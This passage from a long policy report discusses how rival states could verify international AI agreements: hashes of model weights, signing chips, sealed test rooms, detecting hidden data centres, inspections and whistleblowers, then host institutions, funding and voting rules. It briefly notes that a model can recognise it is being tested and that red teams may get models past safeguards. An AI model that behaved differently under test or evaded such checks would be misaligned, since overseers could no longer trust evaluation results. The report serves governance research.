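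All this takes time, and not every system needs it. In advice that UK AISI summarises, the French institute suggests first asking which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. For a crop-disease model, a score for each crop and region is probably enough. A general-purpose model that strangers can use over a network needs the written case. The rates, the hours of attack and the expiry date should be on its first page, because a busy official may read only that page.

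## Checking claims between states that distrust each other

A rival government that reads the report on the electricity claim has doubts that no number of clean trials can remove. The provider may have submitted a more careful model than the one its customers use, or it may run another model at a secret site. The assessor may have chosen easy questions. The provider's government may refuse any closer check because it would expose the model's weights. The American, British and Singaporean institutes resolved their differences by exchanging code and logs, but rivals need checks that work when neither side accepts the other's word.

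The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Is a state's account of its declared training and use accurate? Do those activities comply with the rules? Is the state also using its declared data centres for something else? Does it have data centres that it has not declared? A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, a state that cheats carefully faces about a 20% risk of being caught, however good the other three checks are.

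### Proving which model is running

The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, or hash. A standard program reads the weights file and calculates a short string from it, typically 64 characters long. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string, but changing even one of the model's numbers gives a completely different string. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights. An assessor could therefore record the fingerprint on the day of the test and compare it months later with that of the file on the provider's servers, without taking a copy of the weights.

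A matching fingerprint shows only that the tested file is present. The provider could keep that file for inspectors and answer its customers with another model. If the provider's own machine calculates the fingerprint, the provider could program it to report the expected one. Harmless changes, such as compressing the weights to make the model run faster, also alter the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to approve each one.

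Chips that sign their work could connect the fingerprint to the answers that customers receive:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip's owner cannot read or replace.
2. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software.
3. When the chip runs a model, this software records fingerprints of the weights, the request and the answer, and the chip signs the record with its key.
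4. The inspecting state checks the signature and compares the fingerprint of the weights with that of the tested model.

A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software, but the security of the chips is doubtful. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and they cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protective features. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust keys installed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust keys installed by Huawei.

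Inspectors could instead pick logged requests at random, rerun them through the tested weights on machines they trust, and check whether the answers match. If the provider uses a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random reruns have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a close relative of the tested model might pass. The method also depends on a complete log.

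*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to stop a provider from leaving work out of the log. A device on the data centre's external connection would fingerprint and time-stamp all incoming and outgoing traffic. The provider would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic, and neither side would need to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would presumably also have to check what people carry in and out of the building, because someone could bring in training data or take out finished weights on a disk.

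### Looking for undeclared computers

These checks apply to machines that inspectors know about. Hidden machines are harder to check, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden site could be. It starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of these to particular large data centres, but has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled into China is of the same order of magnitude, so these may largely be the same chips.

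Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with that much cooling stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

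Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. The inspected state's utilities would also have to hand over the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site of 100,000 chips, the size of a planned European gigafactory, could complete the leading training run projected for 2026 within a year. A state might therefore be able to hide enough computing power to train a frontier model, though it would be difficult. The 10,000 threshold comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

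Tracking new chips from the factory is more promising. Besides TSMC, the supply depends on only three makers of fast memory and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the most advanced circuit-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check whether a random sample is where the owners say. If this worked, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. But China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, and even a perfect register of new chips would not account for the million already missing.

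### A room that both sides control

A neutral test site addresses both rigged tests and stolen secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster with two layers of security. The inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it knows the test isn't rigged. The inspected state controls the room. It blocks cables and radio signals, searches people as they leave, and limits how much information gets out.

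For the electricity claim, the two sides would first read the test program and agree on it. The provider would then supply its encrypted weights, and the rival would supply its encrypted test requests. The program would decrypt both inside the sealed machine, run the requests and release only a short result, such as a pass or a fail for each language. If each session released no more than a kilobyte, stealing a two-terabyte model through these results would take two billion sessions.

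A version of this already works between parties that trust each other. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets several parties combine encrypted data for one agreed purpose. Rivals would have to assume that the other side might break the feature, so they would also want the guarded room.

Testing in a secure room does not establish whether the secret questions were fair. To address this, the rival could publish a fingerprint of each question before the test. Afterwards, the two sides would draw a fifth of the questions at random and show them to a panel that both accept. The fingerprints would prove that nobody had swapped the questions, and the other four-fifths would stay secret for another test. The panel would still have to judge the full set from a sample. A secure room also cannot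 stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state helping to develop verification tools could hide a weakness in them and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, is a useful precedent. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the plane before the flight or supply its own.

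### Inspectors, employees and spies

An inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips may also notice how its security works and which hardware has known weaknesses. Limited access is meant to avoid this by showing the inspector only what is needed to settle one question. The inspector might read serial numbers, check seals and review recordings from cameras that reveal tampering, always with an escort, as in nuclear inspections. A list of sites is easier to share than a record of what they compute. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the list would have helped an attacker.

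International inspectors could also check the work of national ones. According to the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in *The Indian Express* article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Under the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), foreign inspectors would interview staff mainly as spot checks on what national authorities report. Governments would have to concede less than they would under a permanent foreign presence, but this approach relies on the regulator whose honesty is in question.

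Interviewers look for contradictions, while protected reporting gives employees a safe way to reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular private meetings between every employee and an inspector would make it harder to identify who talked. Anonymity and cash rewards would also help.

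The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and with that many people there is about a 94% chance that at least one reports it. With a vetted team of 20, the chance falls to 18%. Real employees do not decide independently, and a state that threatens their families could push the 1% close to zero. The teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

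Intelligence services can gather evidence without the monitored state's permission, but their findings are hard to use in a common scheme. An agency may expose its source if it shows its evidence, and rivals have to take its word if it doesn't. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller country could rely on the great powers' interest in watching each other. This would not help it much if both powers preferred to keep quiet about the same violation.

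### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange the tools into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | What it could catch | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False claims about which model, data or code produced a result | Work on chips whose security the owner has broken | Basic versions are common, but probably not safe against a determined state |
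| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and links that the tap cannot reach | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals, with reruns | Declared jobs that take suspiciously long or use too much power | Small jobs within the margin of error | The sensors could be simple, but the methods of analysis are incomplete |
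| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | Work by a small, loyal or closely watched team | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict one another | Well-rehearsed lies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, without the other state's consent | Whatever good counter-intelligence protects | Already in use |

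The technical layers could give the most precise answers, but states could start only the human ones soon. There has been no obvious breakthrough since the paper appeared in July 2025. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by Chinese and Western scholars in late November, still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing. Demand has grown, however. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, prominent figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

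Several layers of checks help because each may catch what another misses. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and worked independently, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. But a state that can intimidate its engineers can also order them to tamper with the sensors, so the real chance of escape is probably higher. Tampering also involves more people, though, any of whom might talk.

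The six layers also cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Using a finished model to attack an electricity network would take far less computing power, so the scheme would probably miss the attack, though it could verify how a provider trained a model and how it serves the public. Lowering the threshold would mean monitoring universities and small companies.

Verification tools can themselves do harm. The paper mentions chips that stop working unless an outside body regularly confirms that their owner is complying. Whoever controls that confirmation can shut down another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any shutdown. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), research of this kind could also guide evaders.

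### Arms control precedents

Arms inspections became acceptable mainly when they were mutual and narrow. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international arrangements, including the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. START I allowed routine and short-notice inspections, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Inspectors watched certain sites around the clock, but they checked only vehicles and containers large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly ignore any delivery too small to contain a server. Practical benefits also made inspections more acceptable, since the IAEA and the OPCW, which polices chemical weapons, both help members with peaceful uses of the technology they monitor.

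Inspectors sometimes missed violations. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the United States rejected one proposal for verifying it because of concerns about companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection even more strongly.

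In other cases, inspectors knew of a violation but could do little about it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council but cannot punish that state.

States have also left or suspended arrangements for political reasons while inspections were working. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspectors in an AI scheme may likewise lose access when relations are worst, so other members should be able to use evidence that does not need the host's consent, such as satellite images and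 chip sales. The scheme should also be able to receive and test tips from outsiders, since outsiders made two of the most important discoveries.

### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research are least dangerous for rivals to share. They consider four dangers: the work may advance AI abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to cause harm. The table gives their reasons for ranking verification research and protocols (written procedures and standards) as easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

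| Area | Reasons for the judgement | Safer or riskier parts |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | It mostly confirms facts that the parties already claim, so it need not reveal new abilities | Work on secure hardware is riskier, because it may require details of existing chips |
| Protocols | They write down what everyone knows, and nobody touches a rival's system | Detailed national security procedures are best left out |
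| Infrastructure | Computing serves almost any purpose, including harmful ones, and a partner could plant a backdoor | General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, carries little risk |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability can improve the model, and weapons tests can reveal secrets | Tests for false or biased answers are much less sensitive |

These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurements of past leaks, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits. Protocols also carry a risk, because states and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own products. Still, the ranking seems sound, and it fits the caution institutes show even towards friendly partners. Thurnherr would share definitions of AI incidents and risk management standards with the whole International Network by default, but would hold back detailed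 reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

If the study is right, the two-part proposal starts with the two hardest areas, because the resource pool is shared infrastructure and the credibility assessment is a set of evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid these areas altogether, but the order should probably change. Rivals could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how to report a test, and by building verification tools together. They could then run joint tests on subjects that reveal little sensitive information. Meanwhile, friendly states could pool their chips separately.

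A small shared cluster might be worth building early, despite the risks, to try out the sealed test room and the signing chips on models that nobody minds losing. According to the study, a rival's progress is also easier to notice on a shared machine than on a private one. If the tools worked, Washington might later allow more chips to go to a pool whose use it could check. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for replacing some country-wide export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. American officials would have to trust the checks, which they have little reason to do yet.

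### Confidence-building measures

States unwilling to admit inspectors can still take voluntary steps. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because a Soviet accident could have started a war. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. During the Cold War, states also invited foreign observers to military exercises and exchanged data on troop movements.

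*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* describes several measures proposed at a workshop. Developers could publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and known risks. Specialists from different countries could try to defeat the same model's safeguards or act out a crisis in a table-top exercise. Governments and companies could also share incident reports and datasets for testing models. These steps need fewer negotiating parties than a treaty, and a government can change or drop them without risking its full credibility.

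The freedom to drop these measures is also their weakness. A system card is another claim by the provider, and a state can stop reporting incidents when it has one to hide. The measures can still make later checking easier, because two governments that have already shared testing methods will have less to argue about when they disagree over a result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share information about emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, with unofficial meetings of experts for the less sensitive subjects. The two governments have since agreed to open a line for reporting AI incidents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The Asia Society expects doubts about intent, access and verification to make such talks fragile (*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic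 Complexities*).

### Grading states

The World Internet Conference wants to put more pressure on states than voluntary steps do. Its plan would grade states' conduct and tie the grade to their reputation. The Conference cites the IAEA's supervision and the WTO's reviews of members' trade policies as models.

A credibility grade could deter minor failings, such as late incident reports or undelivered contributions, especially among governments that want access to the pool. But it might reward a great power that hides a military programme, because graders can mark down only what they find. A state keeps its good grade if it conceals a violation well, but may lose marks if it admits an accident.

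A single grade also doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose one state keeps nine of its ten commitments but breaks the one to declare all its large data centres. Another keeps seven and files three reports late. Counting commitments gives the first state 90% and the second 70%, although the first state's failure is far more worrying.

The greater danger is political, because whoever decides what counts as taking part can settle the result in advance. If the criteria included membership of an organisation based in Shanghai, the United States would lose marks for staying out. The conference's report criticises export controls as harmful to cooperation, so a grader who shared that view could treat American chip rules as a violation. Washington could likewise count distillation as a violation by China. Each side would then cite the grades that suited it and otherwise dismiss the grader. The conference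 foresees disputes about fairness and proposes hearings to review major decisions.

The precedents are also more limited than the proposal. The IAEA reports on whether a state has met particular obligations, and the WTO's reviews are not meant to be a basis for enforcement. An AI body would be safer following these precedents. It could publish a finding on each commitment ("met", "not met" or "not established") with the evidence and the state's reply, and never combine the findings into an overall score. Specific consequences would work better than a general loss of reputation. For instance, a state that refused to declare its data centres could lose the right to have its test results accepted abroad.

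### Classified military systems

Classified military systems would probably stay outside the scheme. Few armed forces would let a rival test the software that picks their targets, because the rival would learn how to defeat it. The six layers also could not reliably find such systems from outside, since narrow military tools often use far too few chips for the layers to detect. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons does not include inspections.

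Other channels can still address military AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) includes a proposal for an official dialogue on military uses that would build on the nuclear agreement. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes using existing defence channels, such as the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, for AI incidents in the physical world.

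A scheme that excludes military systems could still cover the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, which matter for security because criminals and terrorists can use them too. Testing these models also gives evidence of what their military versions can do. If a public model can break into an electricity network with its safeguards off, the military version presumably can too. The tests cannot show what the military version would refuse, because an army can have the safeguards removed.

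States could also declare how many chips they reserve for secret work without revealing what the chips do. Inspectors could check the number by counting machines or measuring power, and examine only the remaining chips closely. A state could hide any violation inside the secret share, so other states would have to judge whether the share was small enough to tolerate. A share of 10,000 chips could not train a frontier model in any useful time, but 100,000 chips could.

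## Choosing who runs the scheme, who pays and who votes

The scheme needs staff to allocate the chip-hours, publish the graded findings and guard the sealed test room. Governments will probably ask who employs them before asking how good the tests are, since a state has little reason to accept a finding from an office it expects its rival to control.

### One body or two

An operator that hands out models has a motive to rate them well. If a red team got the pool's general-purpose model to write a usable plan for attacking a power grid, the operator would have to withdraw the model, explain itself to the ministries that relied on it and perhaps defend next year's budget. The operator also has a less obvious motive to favour large contributors. In the earlier example, State A supplied 60% of the chips, so an operator that marked down A's models would risk losing 37 million of the pool's 61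 million chip-hours a year. Staff could favour a model without falsifying anything, by putting off the hardest tests or settling for "not established" where a stricter office would have kept testing.

Nuclear energy offers precedents for both separating and combining promotion and oversight. In the mid-1970s the United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission, which critics had long accused of promoting the industry it regulated, and moved regulation to a new agency. The IAEA still provides both assistance and inspection, which works mainly because others own the reactors. An AI pool that hosted models would be assessing its own collection.

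*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) assigns the functions to separate bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about the technology, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for work on reducing risks. Trager expects the commission to struggle at first, because there is still little research on advanced AI for it to summarise.

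Separating the assessor from the operator would make assessment slower and more expensive. The reserve for assessors and emergencies, 11 million chip-hours a year, is the output of about 1,800 chips. An assessor that owned those chips could run two campaigns of 800 chips at once. On the shared 10,000 chips it could briefly run twelve, if the operator cleared other work. The extra capacity would matter in the week after someone published a new way around safeguards. Two offices would also compete for the same few specialists. But if they shared chips, the assessor's secret questions would sit on machines that the operator controls.

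A middle course seems best, with one founding agreement and two offices, an operator and an assessor, each with its own head, budget and staff. The agreement would guarantee the assessor's computing hours so that the operator could not cut them in a busy year, and the most sensitive tests would run on a small cluster of the assessor's own. States would still get resources in return for accepting assessment, but no single director would have to weigh a bad result against keeping an important contributor. This only partly solves the problem, because if the same five governments fund both offices, both directors will be under pressure not to offend them.

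### Hosts that already exist

The United Nations has the widest membership and has set up some of the institutions the scheme would need. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted in August, set the rules for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July and discussed the panel's preliminary findings, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) by Yao of Fudan University in Shanghai.

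The panel advises governments on AI in general, but testing a particular model needs full-time staff, computers and a way to keep secrets. No state could veto a UN assessor's reports, because the General Assembly has no vetoes. Enforcement would be harder. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the two leading AI powers, can block action.

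The International Network has the opposite strengths. Its institutes already test models, and their joint exercises showed that they can work out why their results differ. But it has only ten members, not including China, and no treaty requires them to accept one another's findings. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three models for cooperation on safety standards, each with a different set of countries. Admitting China would add the most useful missing member, but it would also make every existing member more careful about what it shared.

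China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest body. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date of the Russian decree and the day the agreement takes effect, so one of the dates may be wrong.

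WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China. Any state can join. WAICO's three priorities are building members' AI capacity, matching technology suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. That makes it a plausible operator for a pool, and Iran has treated it as one. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

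WAICO looks much less suitable as an assessor. Its priorities do not include checking claims, and most members have limited technical capacity. No G7 or EU country had joined when The Business Times published *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, and India had decided to stay out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will become truly pluralistic or end up spreading Chinese standards.

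### Hosts that exist only as proposals

A coalition of bridge powers like the one the Oxford blueprint describes has no institution yet. The nearest political equivalent is the group of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The signatories represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. Some press reports speak of 22 states, but 22 is the number of signatures, which include two from Finland and one from the European Commission's president.

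The signatories want companies to submit to independent testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call does not define the thresholds or create an agency. Its two sponsors lean towards different venues. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on Politico, Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take this up, because they are more focused.

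In May 2026, OpenAI suggested a body with a different membership, led by the United States and including China. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It would have no pool. This membership suits the hardest checks because it includes the two states with the most compute. But China has just founded its own organisation, so it has little reason to accept American leadership. OpenAI is also an awkward sponsor, since the body would oversee it.

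The remaining model comes from financial regulation. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the body would check whether that oversight met minimum standards. Certified countries could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified ones, and taking part in these trade controls could be a condition of certification.

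Their model borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, sends experts to review each country and lists those that fall short. Shlomit Wagman, who worked on those standards for years, argues in Fortune (2026) that they changed behaviour without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty, because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion expensive. Brookings, the American think tank, adds that the standards were formally voluntary but compulsory in practice, since being blacklisted by FATF shut a country out of financial markets.

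SCSP, another American think tank, proposed an AI forum under the G20, with each country's regulators applying the forum's standards. The consultancy Eurasia Group suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which financial authorities watch for systemic risks. The Financial Stability Board's head has urged regulators to prioritise the safe release of advanced AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

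The threat behind the financial model works because nearly every bank needs to deal with banks in member countries. The closest equivalent in AI is access to chips. Losing access would hurt Kenya or Brazil badly, China somewhat, and the United States hardly at all, since American companies design most of the chips. A standards board would therefore have the least influence over the two countries whose models matter most. It could still usefully agree on test procedures and audit the national institutes that carry them out, which would require little secret information.

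The table gives a rough comparison. Its entries on speed and secrecy are judgements, and those for bodies that do not exist yet are little more than guesses.

| Host | Members | Expertise | Speed | Keeping secrets | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Nearly every state | Scientific Panel, no testing staff | Slow | Hard with so many members | A majority in the Assembly, or one permanent member if enforcement reaches the Security Council |
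| International Network | Nine countries and the EU | Best available for testing | Fast on guidance | Fair among friends | Any member can ignore a finding |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, no G7 or EU state | Strong in China, limited in most others | Fast so far | Untested | Its Council, where China has the most to offer |
| Bridge-power coalition | Perhaps 10 to 20 middle powers | Good researchers, few chips | Moderate | Good if it stays small | The largest funders |
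| US-led body with China | Two powers and invited states | Highest | Fast when the two agree | Poor between the two | Either power |
| Standards board | Large economies first | Regulators, with borrowed testers | Fast, since it needs no treaty | Easy, as it handles procedures | Any government that declines to apply the rules |
| Agency in the Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the Commission so far | Still to recruit | Slow if it needs a treaty | Undecided | Undecided |

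No option in the table is good in every column, because pooling and inspection require different memberships. But the two offices do not need the same host. Several pools can coexist, each with its own members and rules, as EuroHPC and WAICO already do in rough form. Rivals do need a shared way to trust each other's test results. The most realistic plan is probably a small standards board that includes the United States and China, audits assessors on both sides and owns no chips. The UN panel could review the board's methods for everyone else.

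### What governments want

Washington's clearest position is its opposition to the UN as host. It objected to the Scientific Panel, and Stubb was flexible about the venue in deference to President Trump's distaste for the UN. It has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue on 26 September. Yao says American policy has turned since 2025 from preventing risks towards competitiveness, citing the repeal of an executive order, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute. The six companies' pledge to use outside auditors is a counterexample, though it is purely domestic.

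China wants the UN to be the main channel and has built its own organisation, WAICO, alongside it. Its foreign ministry presents WAICO as a vehicle for practical cooperation with developing countries, and Xi Jinping has called it an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At its launch Xi also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times reads as a rebuke to American policy. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees a wider shift in Beijing's diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. Neither the ministry's account nor Xi's mentions foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories.

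The EU leans towards verification, but its member states are not united. The Commission's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, as did the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and five other member states. France, Italy and Poland were not among the signatories at the launch. No EU state has joined WAICO, and the EU has little need for another pool because it already has EuroHPC.

Britain was also missing. The UK Prime Minister's Office has since announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible choice in one respect, because it and the UN are the only hosts in the table that include all of the United States, China, India and the EU, but a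 compact of principles would still need an assessor.

Developing countries do not form a bloc on this question. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Kenya also belongs to the International Network. India signed neither the agreement nor the call. According to Yao, the BRICS countries have rejected fragmented and duplicate structures and want the UN at the centre, although several of them then joined WAICO. Many governments are also building their own capacity. Brazil plans to spend about $4 billion on AI over four years, more than the UN is seeking for its entire global fund. A government with that budget may care more about a say in the rules than about free chip-hours.

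### Who pays

The pool's 61 million chip-hours cost about $122 million a year at $2 each. Staff, security and offices might add $78 million, which is a guess, for a total of $200 million. The assessor's part would be about $72 million, made up of $22 million for the reserved hours and $50 million for 200 specialists at $250,000 each.

The first option is dues, which most international organisations charge largely according to the size of each member's economy, according to a Center for Global Development study of China's role in such bodies. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. The second option is gifts, for which the $150 million fuel bank is a benchmark. The third is a levy on companies. The world's AI chips amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a charge per chip is easy to work out.

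| Method | Whole scheme, $200 million a year | Assessor only, $72 million a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues on the UN scale | United States $44 million, China $40 million, all others $116 million | United States $15.8 million, China $14.4 million, all others $41.8 million | A large payer can withhold |
| Gifts equal to the fuel bank's | Lasts nine months | Lasts about two years | Donors lose interest |
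| Levy on every AI chip | $10 a chip each year | $3.60 a chip each year | Governments must agree to collect it |

The levy would be light. A chip that costs $30,000 would owe $10 a year, so a company would save only $1 million a year by hiding 100,000 of them. The owners' tax returns would give assessors another record to compare with satellite images and customs data. The obstacle is political, because most of the money would come from American companies and Congress would have to agree to the levy.

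Assessors have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. A Council on Foreign Relations article on a possible American AI regulator compares this to the position of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. A levy avoids the worst of this conflict if the company cannot choose its assessor and the rate is the same whatever the assessor finds.

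Gifts suit a one-off purchase such as uranium better than a payroll, but they could let the work start early. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, from a Canadian think tank, argues that foundations should set up a temporary body. An American charity gave a third of the fuel bank's money, which supports the idea.

Dues look like the best way to fund the assessor. If the United States stayed out, the other members could cover its $15.8 million share by each paying about 28% more. If dues funded the whole scheme, the same increase would cost them $44 million, and the pool might also lose access to the American chips. So the pool should rely on contributions from states that want to use it, while every member pays for the assessor. A rule from an early wheat agreement, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, would suit the assessor's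 dues. A country that was a year late lost its votes until it paid, but kept its other rights. Under this rule, a state in arrears would still have its systems tested, which is in everyone's interest.

### One vote under three rules

*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) reports that treaties typically give each member one vote, and that the main exceptions concern regional blocs. Large contributors tend to dislike that rule. Suppose the scheme has grown to 23 members. A provides 45% of the contributions, B 25%, C 10%, and twenty small states 1% each. The assessor finds that B has broken its promise to declare its large data centres, and A proposes that members stop recognising B's test results. A, C and eight small states vote in favour. B and the other twelve small states, which use B's cheap services, vote against.

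| Rule | Needed to pass | Votes for | Result | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 12 of 23 states | 10 states | Fails | Any 12 states, even if they contribute only 12% |
| Weighted by contribution | More than 50% of contributions | 63% | Passes | A with C, or A with five small states; B needs A, or C and fifteen small states |
| Double majority | Both of the above | 10 states, 63% | Fails | Anyone who can block under either rule |

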